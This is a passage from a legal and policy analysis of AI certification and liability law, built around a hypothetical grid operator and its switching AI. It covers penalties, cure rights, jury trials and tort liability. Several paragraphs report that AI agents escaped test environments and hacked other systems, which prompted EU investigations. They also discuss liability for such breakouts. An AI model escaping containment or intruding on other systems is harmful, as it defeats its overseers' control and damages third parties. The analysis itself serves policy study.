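S. 3312 requires a company to tell the Secretary of Commerce when it finds that a system fails a standard, but it does not require the company to report incidents. If RouteAid blacked out a city in one of the rare emergencies in which the standard allows it to fail, the certificate would still be true and Redwater would not have to report the blackout to the Commerce Department.

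Employees are often better placed than regulators to spot a false statement. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 percent. In health care, where a whistleblower can often collect a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The sample leaves out undiscovered frauds, and health care differs in other ways, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that rewards help.

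The case of MORSECORP, a defense contractor, shows how this can work for certificates. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance with NIST's security requirements. In July 2022 its consultant put the score at minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. The company didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, and the whistleblower who had sued on the government's behalf received $851,000. Such a suit requires a false claim for government money, so it wouldn't apply to Redwater unless Redwater had a government contract.

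No AI law or bill discussed here pays whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The June draft of the federal bill would have made protection from retaliation a nationwide standard, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The sponsors left that protection out of the July bill, although that bill lets the public report incidents confidentially. S. 3312 allows the Secretary to investigate a tip from a third party but offers no protection or payment to the person who sends it.

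The 2023 text included no power to investigate. The committee's version added one in a short subsection that doesn't mention subpoenas, sworn testimony or entry to a company's premises. An agency generally needs express authority from Congress to demand documents, so Redwater could have declined to cooperate, leaving the department to find another way to get the information.

Redwater could also have cited the bill's exception for trade secrets and "confidential business information". The log of its 1,000 test runs would arguably qualify as both. The Future of Life Institute objected that most of the useful facts about an AI system fall under this exception, and that the Secretary couldn't tell what a company had left out. It proposed limiting the exception to information that isn't necessary to meet the bill's requirements, and keeping what the Secretary receives confidential. That seems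 right, since companies routinely give regulators sensitive information and it is already a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets. Oddly, in 2024 the committee changed the exception in the enforcement section to protect deployers instead of developers, so it now covers Redwater rather than Calder.

Requiring companies to report their own problems is the cheapest way to detect them, but a company can avoid this duty by not concluding that a problem exists. Car makers must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a standard. Some General Motors employees knew about a faulty ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags for about a decade before the company began its recall in February 2014. GM's compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. GM paid $35 million for reporting late, which was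 the legal maximum at the time and equal to about two hours of its revenue. Congress raised the maximum to $105 million the next year.

S. 3312 has the same weakness because the duty begins when the organization "finds" that its system is noncompliant. New York's wording for incidents is better because the time limit starts when the developer has the facts, even if no one there has concluded that an incident occurred.

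### From notice to penalty under S. 3312

If the department, not Redwater, discovers that nobody tested version 4.2, the U.S. Senate's 2024 text requires the Secretary to immediately notify Redwater and order it to fix the problem. Redwater must confirm receipt in writing without undue delay. Within 10 days it must report what was wrong, how the problem was discovered, what it has done to fix it, and what it has done for the people affected. The Secretary then decides whether the remedy is sufficient, and can take enforcement action only if it isn't.

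The section on certification gives no deadline for the remedy. Redwater could file its report on time, promise a new version by the autumn and keep using the old one. The Secretary would then have to decide at what point the delay made the remedy insufficient.

The strongest sanction is a ban on deploying critical-impact systems, which the Secretary may impose only for an intentional violation. The institute thought intent would be very hard to prove without internal messages admitting it. That is probably true of the false certificate, and Redwater was only careless there. But the ban also covers intentional violations of the Secretary's orders. If the Secretary orders Redwater to fix RouteAid and the company decides to ignore this, the order and its reply make the violation easy to prove.

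The Secretary can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who may ask a federal judge for an injunction to stop a violation of section 207. The violation doesn't have to be intentional. The section obliges a company to remedy a noncompliant system, so a judge could presumably order Redwater to repair RouteAid or switch it off. The injunction is therefore more useful than the ban, although it takes longer to get.

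None of this helps when a system is dangerous in a way that no standard covers. The U.S. Senate's 2023 text bars the Secretary from keeping a critical-impact system from the public because of what the company's risk assessment reveals. Such a decision would have been difficult anyway, because a company had to finish its assessment 30 days before release but had 90 days to submit its report, which could arrive two months after release. The institute wanted the Secretary to have the power to block a release if the assessment showed an unacceptable risk.

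There is a case for the senators' choice, because a company will write a less frank assessment if a frank one could make it lose its product. But the bill could have let the Secretary treat a worrying assessment as grounds for an independent test and act on the result. A company would then gain little by leaving things out, because the Secretary could also test the system for other reasons.

In 2024 the committee added developers to the list of violators against whom the Secretary "shall take an action", but the clauses on fines and bans still name only deployers. If Calder, a developer, refused to give Redwater the information it owed, the government could ask a judge to compel disclosure but couldn't fine Calder, however long the refusal had lasted. The July FRONTIER bill has a similar gap, since it forbids an IVO to lie in its reports but provides fines only for the developer.

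### What one false certificate could cost

The senators took their penalty from export-control law. Section 4819 of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Commerce fine a violator up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The 2023 text of S. 3312 uses the same formula and nearly the same list of factors for setting the amount, such as the seriousness of the violation and the violator's record of disclosing it.

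S. 3312 only partly matches export law. Unlike S. 3312, export law requires an agency hearing on the record before a civil penalty. It also lets the Secretary take away a violator's right to export without proving intent.

The formula fits exports better than AI. A shipment of machine tools has a price, but as the institute pointed out, a false certificate for software that a company uses itself involves no transaction. In 2024 the committee responded by using twice the value of the "artificial intelligence system product deployed". That leaves unclear whether the value is what Redwater paid for the software, what it would cost to replace or what it earns. If Redwater rented a chatbot for $30,000 a year to control the same switches, the maximum penalty might fall to $300,000, although the danger would be at least as great.

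The wording also contains a mistake. The first amount is a maximum ("not to exceed $300,000"), but the second is fixed at twice the value. Read literally, the fine for a $2 million system is $4 million, with no power to set a lower one. The clause on mitigating factors suggests that the senators didn't mean this, and adding "not to exceed" to the second amount would fix it.

To compare the laws, suppose a company with $10 billion in annual turnover trains frontier models and also uses a $2 million AI system to run part of a power grid, so any of these laws could apply to it. It makes one false statement of compliance, has no earlier violations, and leaves the statement uncorrected for 90 days after a regulator objects.

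| Law or bill | Calculation | Maximum | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, 2024 text | 2 × $2 million | $4 million | The value is the purchase price, and the remedy was insufficient |
| California SB 53 | One violation | $1 million | The statement concerns catastrophic risk or the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | One first violation | $1 million | As for California; a later violation would cost up to $3 million |
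| FRONTIER Act, July | 90 × $1 million | $90 million | The violation continues every day |
| EU AI Act | 3% × $10 billion | $300 million | The company is a provider and has broken one of a provider's duties |

The EU figure uses the percentage because it is much higher than the alternative of €15 million. If the company had only given a national authority misleading information in reply to a request about a high-risk system, the ceiling would be 1 percent, or $100 million. The high-risk duties haven't started yet, but the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent since August 2026.

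The FRONTIER figure is the least certain. The U.S. House bill makes each day on which a violation "continues" a separate violation. A developer that isn't following its framework plainly violates the law every day, but a false statement is arguably complete once made, in which case the maximum is $1 million. The bill also bans false statements only in the report that accompanies a new model, and only if the developer knows they are inaccurate, so the government would have more to prove than in New York or California. Trahan's revision could change all of this.

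False registration carries smaller daily fines. For 90 days, they would come to $900,000 under the July bill and $90,000 in New York.

S. 3312 has no daily multiplier, but the Secretary could count violations separately. If the company also failed to report within 10 days and disobeyed the order to fix the system, the fines for the three violations would total $12 million, or 0.12 percent of its turnover. The institute calculated that a $300,000 fine would be 0.00014 percent of Microsoft's annual revenue, and it wanted the maximum to be a percentage of a company's receipts. The EU's figures show the effect of a percentage-based maximum. A drafter who prefers a fixed sum should at least add a daily charge, because a one-time fine gives a company no reason to correct the certificate quickly.

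### The right to cure

A company with a right to cure can avoid punishment by fixing the violation after the government points it out. The institute objects that this gives the company little reason to comply before it gets a letter. It described a 15-day cure period, which the 2023 text gives to websites that use generative AI and to companies in the lower tier. The section on certificates has no fixed period, so the objection is stronger there.

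Suppose retesting RouteAid would cost Redwater $500,000 and the department discovers one false certificate in ten. The fine would have to exceed $5 million for skipping the test to cost more, on average, than running it, but S. 3312's maximum is $4 million. With a right to cure, the expected fine is close to zero, because Redwater can wait for the department's letter and run the test then.

Some evidence favors cure periods. California's consumer privacy law used to give businesses 30 days to fix a violation after notice. In July 2021, after a year of enforcement, the state's attorney general reported that 75 percent of the businesses he had notified had complied within that time. When a law is new and companies misunderstand it, a cure period can change a lot of behavior with little enforcement effort. The 75 percent figure doesn't show how many businesses had put off complying because they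 expected a warning first. California ended the automatic right to cure in 2023.

A company's right to cure, meaning to fix a violation without being fined, should depend on what made the certificate wrong. If Redwater had tested the right version carefully and a later test found a failure, it should have a fixed period, perhaps 15 days, to repair or withdraw the system. The same could apply if it discovered its own mistake and reported it promptly. But a company that certified something it had never checked shouldn't have this right, because the law is supposed to prevent careless certification, and repairing the software afterward doesn't undo it. The institute would abolish the right to cure altogether, which would be simpler but would remove a reason for companies to come forward.

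### New York's false cybersecurity certificates

New York has punished similar false certificates for several years. Since 2018 its Department of Financial Services has required banks, insurers and other licensed companies to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rule. The rule has specific requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (asking for more than a password) for people logging in to the company's network from outside.

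| Company | Settlement | Sum | Years of the certificates at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Securities | April 2021 | $3 million | 2019 |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | May 2021 | $1.8 million | 2018 |
| Carnival | June 2022 | $5 million | 2018 to 2020 |
| EyeMed | October 2022 | $4.5 million | 2017 to 2020 |

These sums also cover other violations, such as weak security or late reporting, so they aren't penalties for false certificates alone. In August 2022, the cryptocurrency arm of the brokerage Robinhood paid $30 million in a case that included an improper cybersecurity certificate, but much of that case concerned the company's controls against money laundering.

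In all four cases in the table, hackers had broken into the company before the department challenged its certificates. The department could then compare what the company had certified with what investigators found, and a missing login control is easy to prove. Routine examinations also helped. In 2020, examiners discovered that Residential Mortgage Services had failed to report a breach from the previous year, and the company paid $1.5 million. There is little sign that anyone detected a false certificate just by reading it.

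A grid operator's software may work badly without ever causing a breach or an accident that reveals the problem. An AI regulator that copied New York's rule would therefore need its own examiners or test laboratory, or it would mostly punish companies after the harm was done.

The department changed the certificate in November 2023. A company must now either certify that it "materially complied" during the previous year or admit that it didn't, identify the requirements it missed and give a timetable for meeting them. Its highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign. The option to admit noncompliance is worth copying, because under S. 3312 a company that knew of a small defect would have to certify falsely or not certify at all.

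### Enforcement against AI companies in 2026

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months, though there has been at least one public accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model that good at hacking. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

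The EU may act first. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report from 4 December, said the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can check what a provider does with a model on the market, but not the experiments done before its release.

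Those cases began with the companies' own disclosures. If a company that discloses an incident is fined up to 3 percent of turnover, while one that stays silent usually faces no penalty, the next company will have a reason to define its incidents narrowly. The Commission could reduce this problem by publicly giving credit for prompt disclosure when it sets a fine. S. 3312 allows the same kind of credit in the clause it took from export law.

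The fastest action of the year was the Commerce Department's use of export controls, which kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from 12 June to 1 July. It involved no false statement. Export law gives the department broad power over who receives sensitive technology and exempts most of its decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. The government could therefore remove a model in days without showing that Anthropic had broken a safety standard or misled anyone. That speed would be valuable in an emergency, but a company can't prepare for an unpublished requirement, and outsiders can't tell whether the department was right.

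### FRONTIER's emergency orders

The July FRONTIER bill would replace that improvised power with a statutory one. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs.

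The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order expires within 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding each time.

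A developer can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June lasted 19 days. Under this bill, a suspension of that length could begin and end before any judge had looked at the evidence. A drafter could allow an early appeal limited to whether the Secretary had any reasonable basis for the order, and leave the order in force during the appeal.

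The term "imminent catastrophic risk" is also defined loosely, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Read literally, the risk must exist now, but the deaths could be years away. A judge might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close. Congress could settle this by defining the term as a substantial likelihood of catastrophic harm within a stated period, such as 90 days.

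Anyone who violates an order faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring ten years in prison. Our company with $10 billion in turnover takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not stop it if most of that revenue came from the suspended model, though the threat of prison probably would. The Attorney General could also get an injunction without having to prove irreparable harm, which is usually required.

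The bill would make these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. According to the summary from Trahan's office, this would bind "any federal actor". But it wouldn't necessarily prevent another episode like June's, because the government could say it was acting instead to keep technology from a foreign rival. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the reason.

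Emergency orders and certificates deal with different failures. A developer can tell the truth about every test and still have a model that becomes dangerous when someone finds a new way to misuse it.

### Juries and fines set by an agency

Under S. 3312, the Secretary of Commerce would decide that Redwater had violated the law and would also set the fine. The Supreme Court made that arrangement much harder to defend in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, decided on 27 June 2024. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, who ran two hedge funds, of misleading investors. One of the agency's own judges heard the case, and the SEC ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay $300,000. The Court held 6–3 that imposing the fine this way violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled fraud, a kind of case juries had decided for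 centuries.

A false certificate also resembles fraud, so Redwater would have a strong argument for a jury. The government would have a better chance of avoiding a jury if the fine were for filing late, which has no obvious counterpart in the old common law. In 1977 the Court allowed an agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, and *Jarkesy* distinguished that decision without overruling it.

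The government might also argue that Congress took the penalty from export law, where the Commerce Department has imposed fines for decades, but that probably wouldn't help. The Court allowed agencies to decide some matters that have traditionally belonged to the political branches, such as immigration and duties on imports. Export fines could plausibly fall within that exception, but not fines over software that an American company uses on an American power line.

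In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the largest wireless carriers nearly $200 million in total for selling access to customers' locations. The FCC argued that its process was different from the SEC's because a carrier could refuse to pay. The Justice Department would then have to sue, and a jury would consider the case afresh. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in AT&T's case in April 2025, but two other appeals courts accepted it in Verizon's and T-Mobile's cases. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to resolve the conflict.

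S. 3312 would be hard to defend even on the FCC's argument, because the Communications Act expressly provides for a new trial in the collection suit, while S. 3312 only allows the Attorney General to sue to "collect a civil penalty upon a finding of noncompliance". The bill doesn't specify whether the Secretary or the court makes that finding. If the Secretary does, the jury would have nothing left to decide.

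A drafter can avoid this dispute by having the government sue for the penalty from the start, as the July FRONTIER bill does. A jury would decide whether the company had violated the law, and the judge could then set the amount under *Tull v. United States*, a 1987 Supreme Court decision. Suits are slower and more expensive than agency orders, so the government would bring fewer suits and settle more of them. The Secretary should therefore keep the power to order a company to fix or stop using a system, since *Jarkesy* concerned fines meant to punish, not such orders.

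The Seventh Amendment doesn't bind the states, so *Jarkesy* doesn't affect the settlements that New York's Department of Financial Services reaches over cybersecurity certificates. The same department will house the office that runs the RAISE Act. That office can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration, but only the state's attorney general can seek the larger penalties, and must do so in court.

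## How a certificate affects liability for harm

Any fine that Redwater paid for a false certificate would go to the US Treasury, not to the people whose power failed. The Senate's 2024 text of S. 3312 gives victims no private right to sue, and federal judges have rarely read such a right into a statute since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*. The bill also has no safe harbor, a rule that would protect Redwater from some liability because it had certified its system. Victims would have to rely on state tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, and a court would have to decide how much the certificate mattered.

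Lawsuits have become more important to AI policy because the Trump administration says it prefers them to new rules. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and there are few precedents on who pays when a developer built the model and somebody else gave it instructions.

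### What breaking or meeting a standard proves

Most victims would sue for negligence. They would have to prove that Redwater took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused their harm. The doctrine of negligence per se can make the first part easier to prove. If a company breaks a safety law without an excuse, and lawmakers wrote that law to prevent this kind of accident and protect this kind of victim, the court treats the violation as negligence, though some states treat it only as evidence of negligence.

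S. 3312 fits the doctrine badly, because it doesn't plainly forbid running a noncompliant system. Redwater's lawyers would argue that the company broke a paperwork rule, and that this violation didn't cause the blackout. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926). A chiropractor had practiced medicine without a license, and his patient became paralyzed. The court held that she still had to prove he had treated her carelessly, because the missing license hadn't injured her. A ban on operating a noncompliant system would therefore help victims as well as the Commerce Department.

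The regulatory compliance defense is the reverse argument, that a company took enough care because it met the government's standard. In most states, compliance is evidence the jury can consider, but it doesn't decide the case, since a standard usually sets a minimum. Texas gives compliance more weight, presuming that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. The victim can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

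Congress addressed the compliance defense directly for cars. Under a saving clause in section 30103(e) of title 49, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". S. 3312 does not contain this sentence.

Even with a saving clause, a federal standard sometimes defeats a lawsuit. In 1992 Alexis Geier was seriously injured when she crashed her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree while wearing her seat belt. She argued that Honda should have installed an airbag. The federal standard at the time required automatic protection in only some of each maker's new cars, and it let the maker choose between airbags and other devices. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda. It held that the saving clause stops a company from claiming that compliance automatically excuses it, but does not protect suits that conflict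 with federal policy. The Transportation Department had wanted to introduce several devices gradually, partly to lower costs and win public acceptance. The Court concluded that the standard was not a minimum, and that a jury verdict requiring airbags in every car would have defeated its purpose.

Eleven years later, in *Williamson v. Mazda*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited *Geier*. Thanh Williamson died in a Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt in a rear aisle seat, and two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let Mazda install either kind of belt in that seat. The Court unanimously let her family's suit go ahead because the Department of Transportation had allowed the choice mainly for cost reasons and had no wider policy that depended on manufacturers having that choice.

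An AI company could find some evidence that its case resembled Geier's in S. 3312, which directs the Secretary to consider whether a TEVV standard takes into account "the diversity of methodologies and innovative technologies" available to meet it. Redwater could argue that the Secretary had deliberately let companies choose among methods, and that a jury shouldn't hold it liable for a permitted choice. Congress could largely avoid the dispute by adding a saving clause and stating that every TEVV standard is a minimum.

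### One blackout, four certificates

Suppose an ice storm in January 2029 overloads one of Redwater's lines. RouteAid opens the wrong switches, and 300,000 people lose power for 14 hours. A man who depends on an electric ventilator dies. Metal hardens inside a foundry's furnaces and ruins them, and a restaurant loses an evening's business.

The restaurant will probably get nothing whatever the certificate contained, because most states don't allow negligence suits over purely financial losses. The others may have trouble too. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against a utility by a tenant who fell on a dark staircase during the 1977 blackout. The landlord, not the tenant, was the utility's customer for the stairway lights, and the judges feared unlimited liability if the utility had to compensate everyone. Redwater sells transmission to local utilities,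 so on that reasoning it might owe households nothing. Many utilities also have regulator-approved tariffs that exclude liability for ordinary negligence.

The table assumes a state where the family and the foundry can sue Redwater. It also assumes that Redwater hired a testing firm, Tallis, to check its results, although S. 3312 wouldn't have required this.

| Certificate | Redwater (deployer) | Calder (developer) | Signing officer | Tallis (auditor) |
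|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Victims, for negligence, with compliance as evidence of care | Victims, if a defect in Calder's model caused the failure | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Careless | Victims, for negligence and perhaps negligence per se | Same as above | Victims, only if the officer was personally careless about running RouteAid | Redwater for breach of contract, and perhaps victims for negligence |
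| Knowingly false | Victims, for gross negligence, with punitive damages possible | Same as above | Victims, for keeping a system in use that the officer knew was unsafe | Victims, if Tallis was careless or joined in the deception |
| True, but to a weak standard | Victims, for negligence, unless *Geier* blocks the suit | Same as above | Probably nobody | Probably nobody, if Tallis only agreed to apply the standard |

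**True certificate.** RouteAid passed 996 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, and the storm was one of the rare cases in which it fails. The family can still argue that a reasonable operator would have had a person watching the switches on such a night. Redwater will show the jury its certificate and test log, which should help, but the test measured how the software performed, and the family's complaint is about how Redwater used it.

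**Careless certificate.** Redwater has certified version 4.2 without testing it. In a test of 1,000 emergencies, it would have passed only 969, failing 31 where the standard allows 5. If version 4.2 fails every emergency that a barely compliant system would fail, then 26 of its 31 failures, or 84 percent, are due to its falling short of the standard. That is well above the "more likely than not" that a civil court requires to establish causation. Had version 4.2 failed only 6 times, the figure would be 17 percent, and this argument would fail. Replaying the night's data on version 4.1, which had passed the test, would provide better evidence.

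Victims who sued could also demand Redwater's internal records, probably starting with the file behind the certificate.

**Knowingly false certificate.** Redwater's chief operating officer read a report showing 969 successes and signed a certificate claiming 997. Running the system anyway looks like gross negligence, which would usually defeat a tariff's protection and could bring punitive damages. Officers are liable for wrongs they commit themselves, though not for the company's wrongs merely because of their position. The signature matters mainly as proof of what this officer knew.

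The victims should sue over the unsafe operation of the grid and use the certificate as evidence, because federal law could preempt a case based entirely on the lie. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients claimed that a consultant had deceived the Food and Drug Administration to get bone screws onto the market. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the claim because punishing fraud on an agency is the agency's job. A court could apply the same reasoning to a lie to the Secretary of Commerce.

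**True certificate to a weak standard.** Suppose none of the 1,000 emergencies involved ice. Redwater complied, but a jury could ask why a company with lines in a cold region never tested for ice. Courts have long refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tug owners lost barges in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. A federal appeals court found the owners liable even though most tugs had no such radios. The victims couldn't sue the Commerce Department for writing a poor test, because the government is immune from suits over such policy choices. If Redwater also won on *Geier*, the victims would have no remedy except, possibly, a claim against Calder.

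That would be a product liability claim, and it would be difficult in all four versions. Courts are still deciding whether software is a "product". In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app go ahead against the company, but the parties later settled. Calder would also argue that it supplied only a component, which Redwater had retrained on its own grid data. Redwater might have a better claim against Calder than the victims would, if Calder had broken a promise in its contract with Redwater or lied about its training data.

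Tallis's position depends on the kind of loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender they had no contract with, partly because such liability could be unlimited. Courts are more willing to compensate people when a careless inspector exposed them to physical danger. For example, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV had relied on inspections that PIP knew about in advance. In 2021 an appeals court in Paris found TÜV negligent and liable to many of the women who had received the implants.

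An auditor that fears such a judgment has a reason to look in the warehouse. The June draft of the federal frontier bill would have removed much of that reason for IVOs because, as IAPP noted, it shielded them from liability. The sponsors kept nearly complete protection in July. Some limit on liability is reasonable, since without one a single catastrophe could bankrupt every firm willing to do the work. But capping liability at the amount of a compulsory insurance policy would protect the firms and still make careless work expensive.

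### Trading certification for protection

California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, would have given certified AI developers a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The state's attorney general could have designated private bodies to certify them. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year.

Illinois's SB 3444 would require less. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a developer would escape liability for "critical harms" if it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* requires the developer's framework to describe "whether and how" it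 will use third parties to assess risk, so a developer could apparently say it uses none and still qualify for the protection.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, who had cosponsored S. 3312, introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. It would protect developers from many lawsuits if they disclosed information such as their training data and evaluation methods, on the theory that professionals could then judge when to trust the tools. The act wouldn't help Calder, because RouteAid opens switches without waiting for a professional's judgment.

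| Proposal | Condition | Who gets protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Certification by a state-designated private body | Developer | Apparently not enacted before the two-year session ended on 31 August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Published reports, and no intentional or reckless conduct | Developer | Apparently not enacted; Illinois adopted SB 315 instead |
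| FRONTIER Act, July | Federal license | IVO | In committee, with a revised version released in November |
| RISE Act | Published technical information | Developer | Not enacted; lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 |

One argument for these trades is that they provide certainty. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer learns whether it took enough care only when a jury decides, years later. Under a safe harbor, it knows in advance what to do and gets a large reward for doing it. Insurers also want predictability. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A certificate with a known legal effect might make insurers more willing to cover the risk.

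Congress did something similar in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets the Department of Homeland Security approve antiterrorism products and services and limits the seller's liability after an attack. In 2017 a gunman fatally shot 60 people at a Las Vegas concert. MGM Resorts, which owned the venue, sued more than 1,000 survivors and relatives in 2018, asking judges to declare that the approval of its security contractor also protected MGM. It settled for up to $800 million before any court resolved the question. A drafter should therefore specify which companies and harms a certificate covers.

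The main argument against a full shield is that it leaves a certified company with no financial reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose certification is voluntary and costs Redwater $500,000 a year. Without it, Redwater faces a 2 percent yearly chance of a blackout that would cost it $40 million in damages, an expected loss of $800,000, so certification with a full shield is a good bargain. Now suppose a backup controller costing $300,000 a year would halve the chance of a blackout. Redwater would save $400,000 a year in expected damages by buying the controller if it had no shield, but nothing if it had one. A shielded Redwater therefore leaves the controller out, and the public bears the extra risk.

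This wouldn't matter if the standard required the backup controller, but tests of frontier AI are too unreliable to support standards that good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that when outsiders do check AI systems, the company still selects them. A liability shield would make a lenient assessor more valuable to its client.

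On this evidence, a complete shield from liability would be a mistake for frontier models. Partial protection could work for products such as grid software, which have better tests. Texas's rebuttable presumption is a good starting point, if it covers only the risks the standard tests and applies only when someone other than the company chose the assessor. Congress could also require companies to carry insurance in return for the protection. Nuclear power plants have had a cap on their liability since 1957, but each site must carry $500 million of private cover, and the industry shares further losses up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Victims of a reactor accident would therefore at least have money to claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more study of how to combine approaches to liability for AI agents, and that study should include compulsory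 insurance.

### Making developers pay

As of late 2026, the main federal proposals on liability have moved the other way. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, a rule they call ambitious.

The word "unintended" fills a gap that recent incidents exposed. The main federal hacking law punishes people who *intentionally* enter a computer without permission. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and into another company's network, its developer may not have intended it. The victim has no contract with the developer and may struggle to prove carelessness, because the developer has all the evidence. Under the SAFE rule, the victim could base a claim on what the model did.

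The blackout is a harder case. RouteAid was carrying out Redwater's request to relieve an overload, and did it badly. If "actions against third parties" means that a model attacks outsiders, Calder isn't liable, but if it means any harmful act that nobody wanted, Calder could have to pay for a failure that Redwater's retraining caused. The sponsors have asked for comments on the draft, and this ambiguity is worth raising. They should also settle whether a certificate or an approved safeguard gives the developer any defense, and whether a developer that pays can recover a share from the deployer.

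Economists have argued since a 1980 paper by Steven Shavell that liability without fault gives a company a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, as well as to take precautions, because it must pay for the harm it causes even when it was careful. This rule suits internal experiments with agents that can hack, but it is less suited to the sale of a model to a power company, because Calder can't see Redwater's control room and might stop selling to utilities.

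Other members of Congress have similar aims. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Senate Commerce Committee's top Democrat published a plan on catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

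The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty among the grounds for a claim. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm occurred earlier. A developer could therefore face claims over a model it released before the law existed, which is hard to justify if the aim is to change how companies build models.

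These bills need a rule for retrained models such as Calder's. The AI LEAD Act would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a system as a developer, which could make Redwater responsible for the retrained C-3. A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would keep the original developer responsible unless the change was both substantial and unforeseeable. Calder surely expected a grid operator to train the model on grid data, so it would stay liable, though a court could divide the damages according to each company's contribution. The second approach is better for victims, who wouldn't have to guess which company's training caused the fault. The institute's separate strict liability bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would leave existing negligence and product claims in place. It would also void contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's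 losses, so a large developer couldn't use its bargaining power to push the whole risk back onto a small water company.

### Buyers, investors and consumers

A company may repeat its certificate to people other than the regulator, and each audience has its own legal protection.

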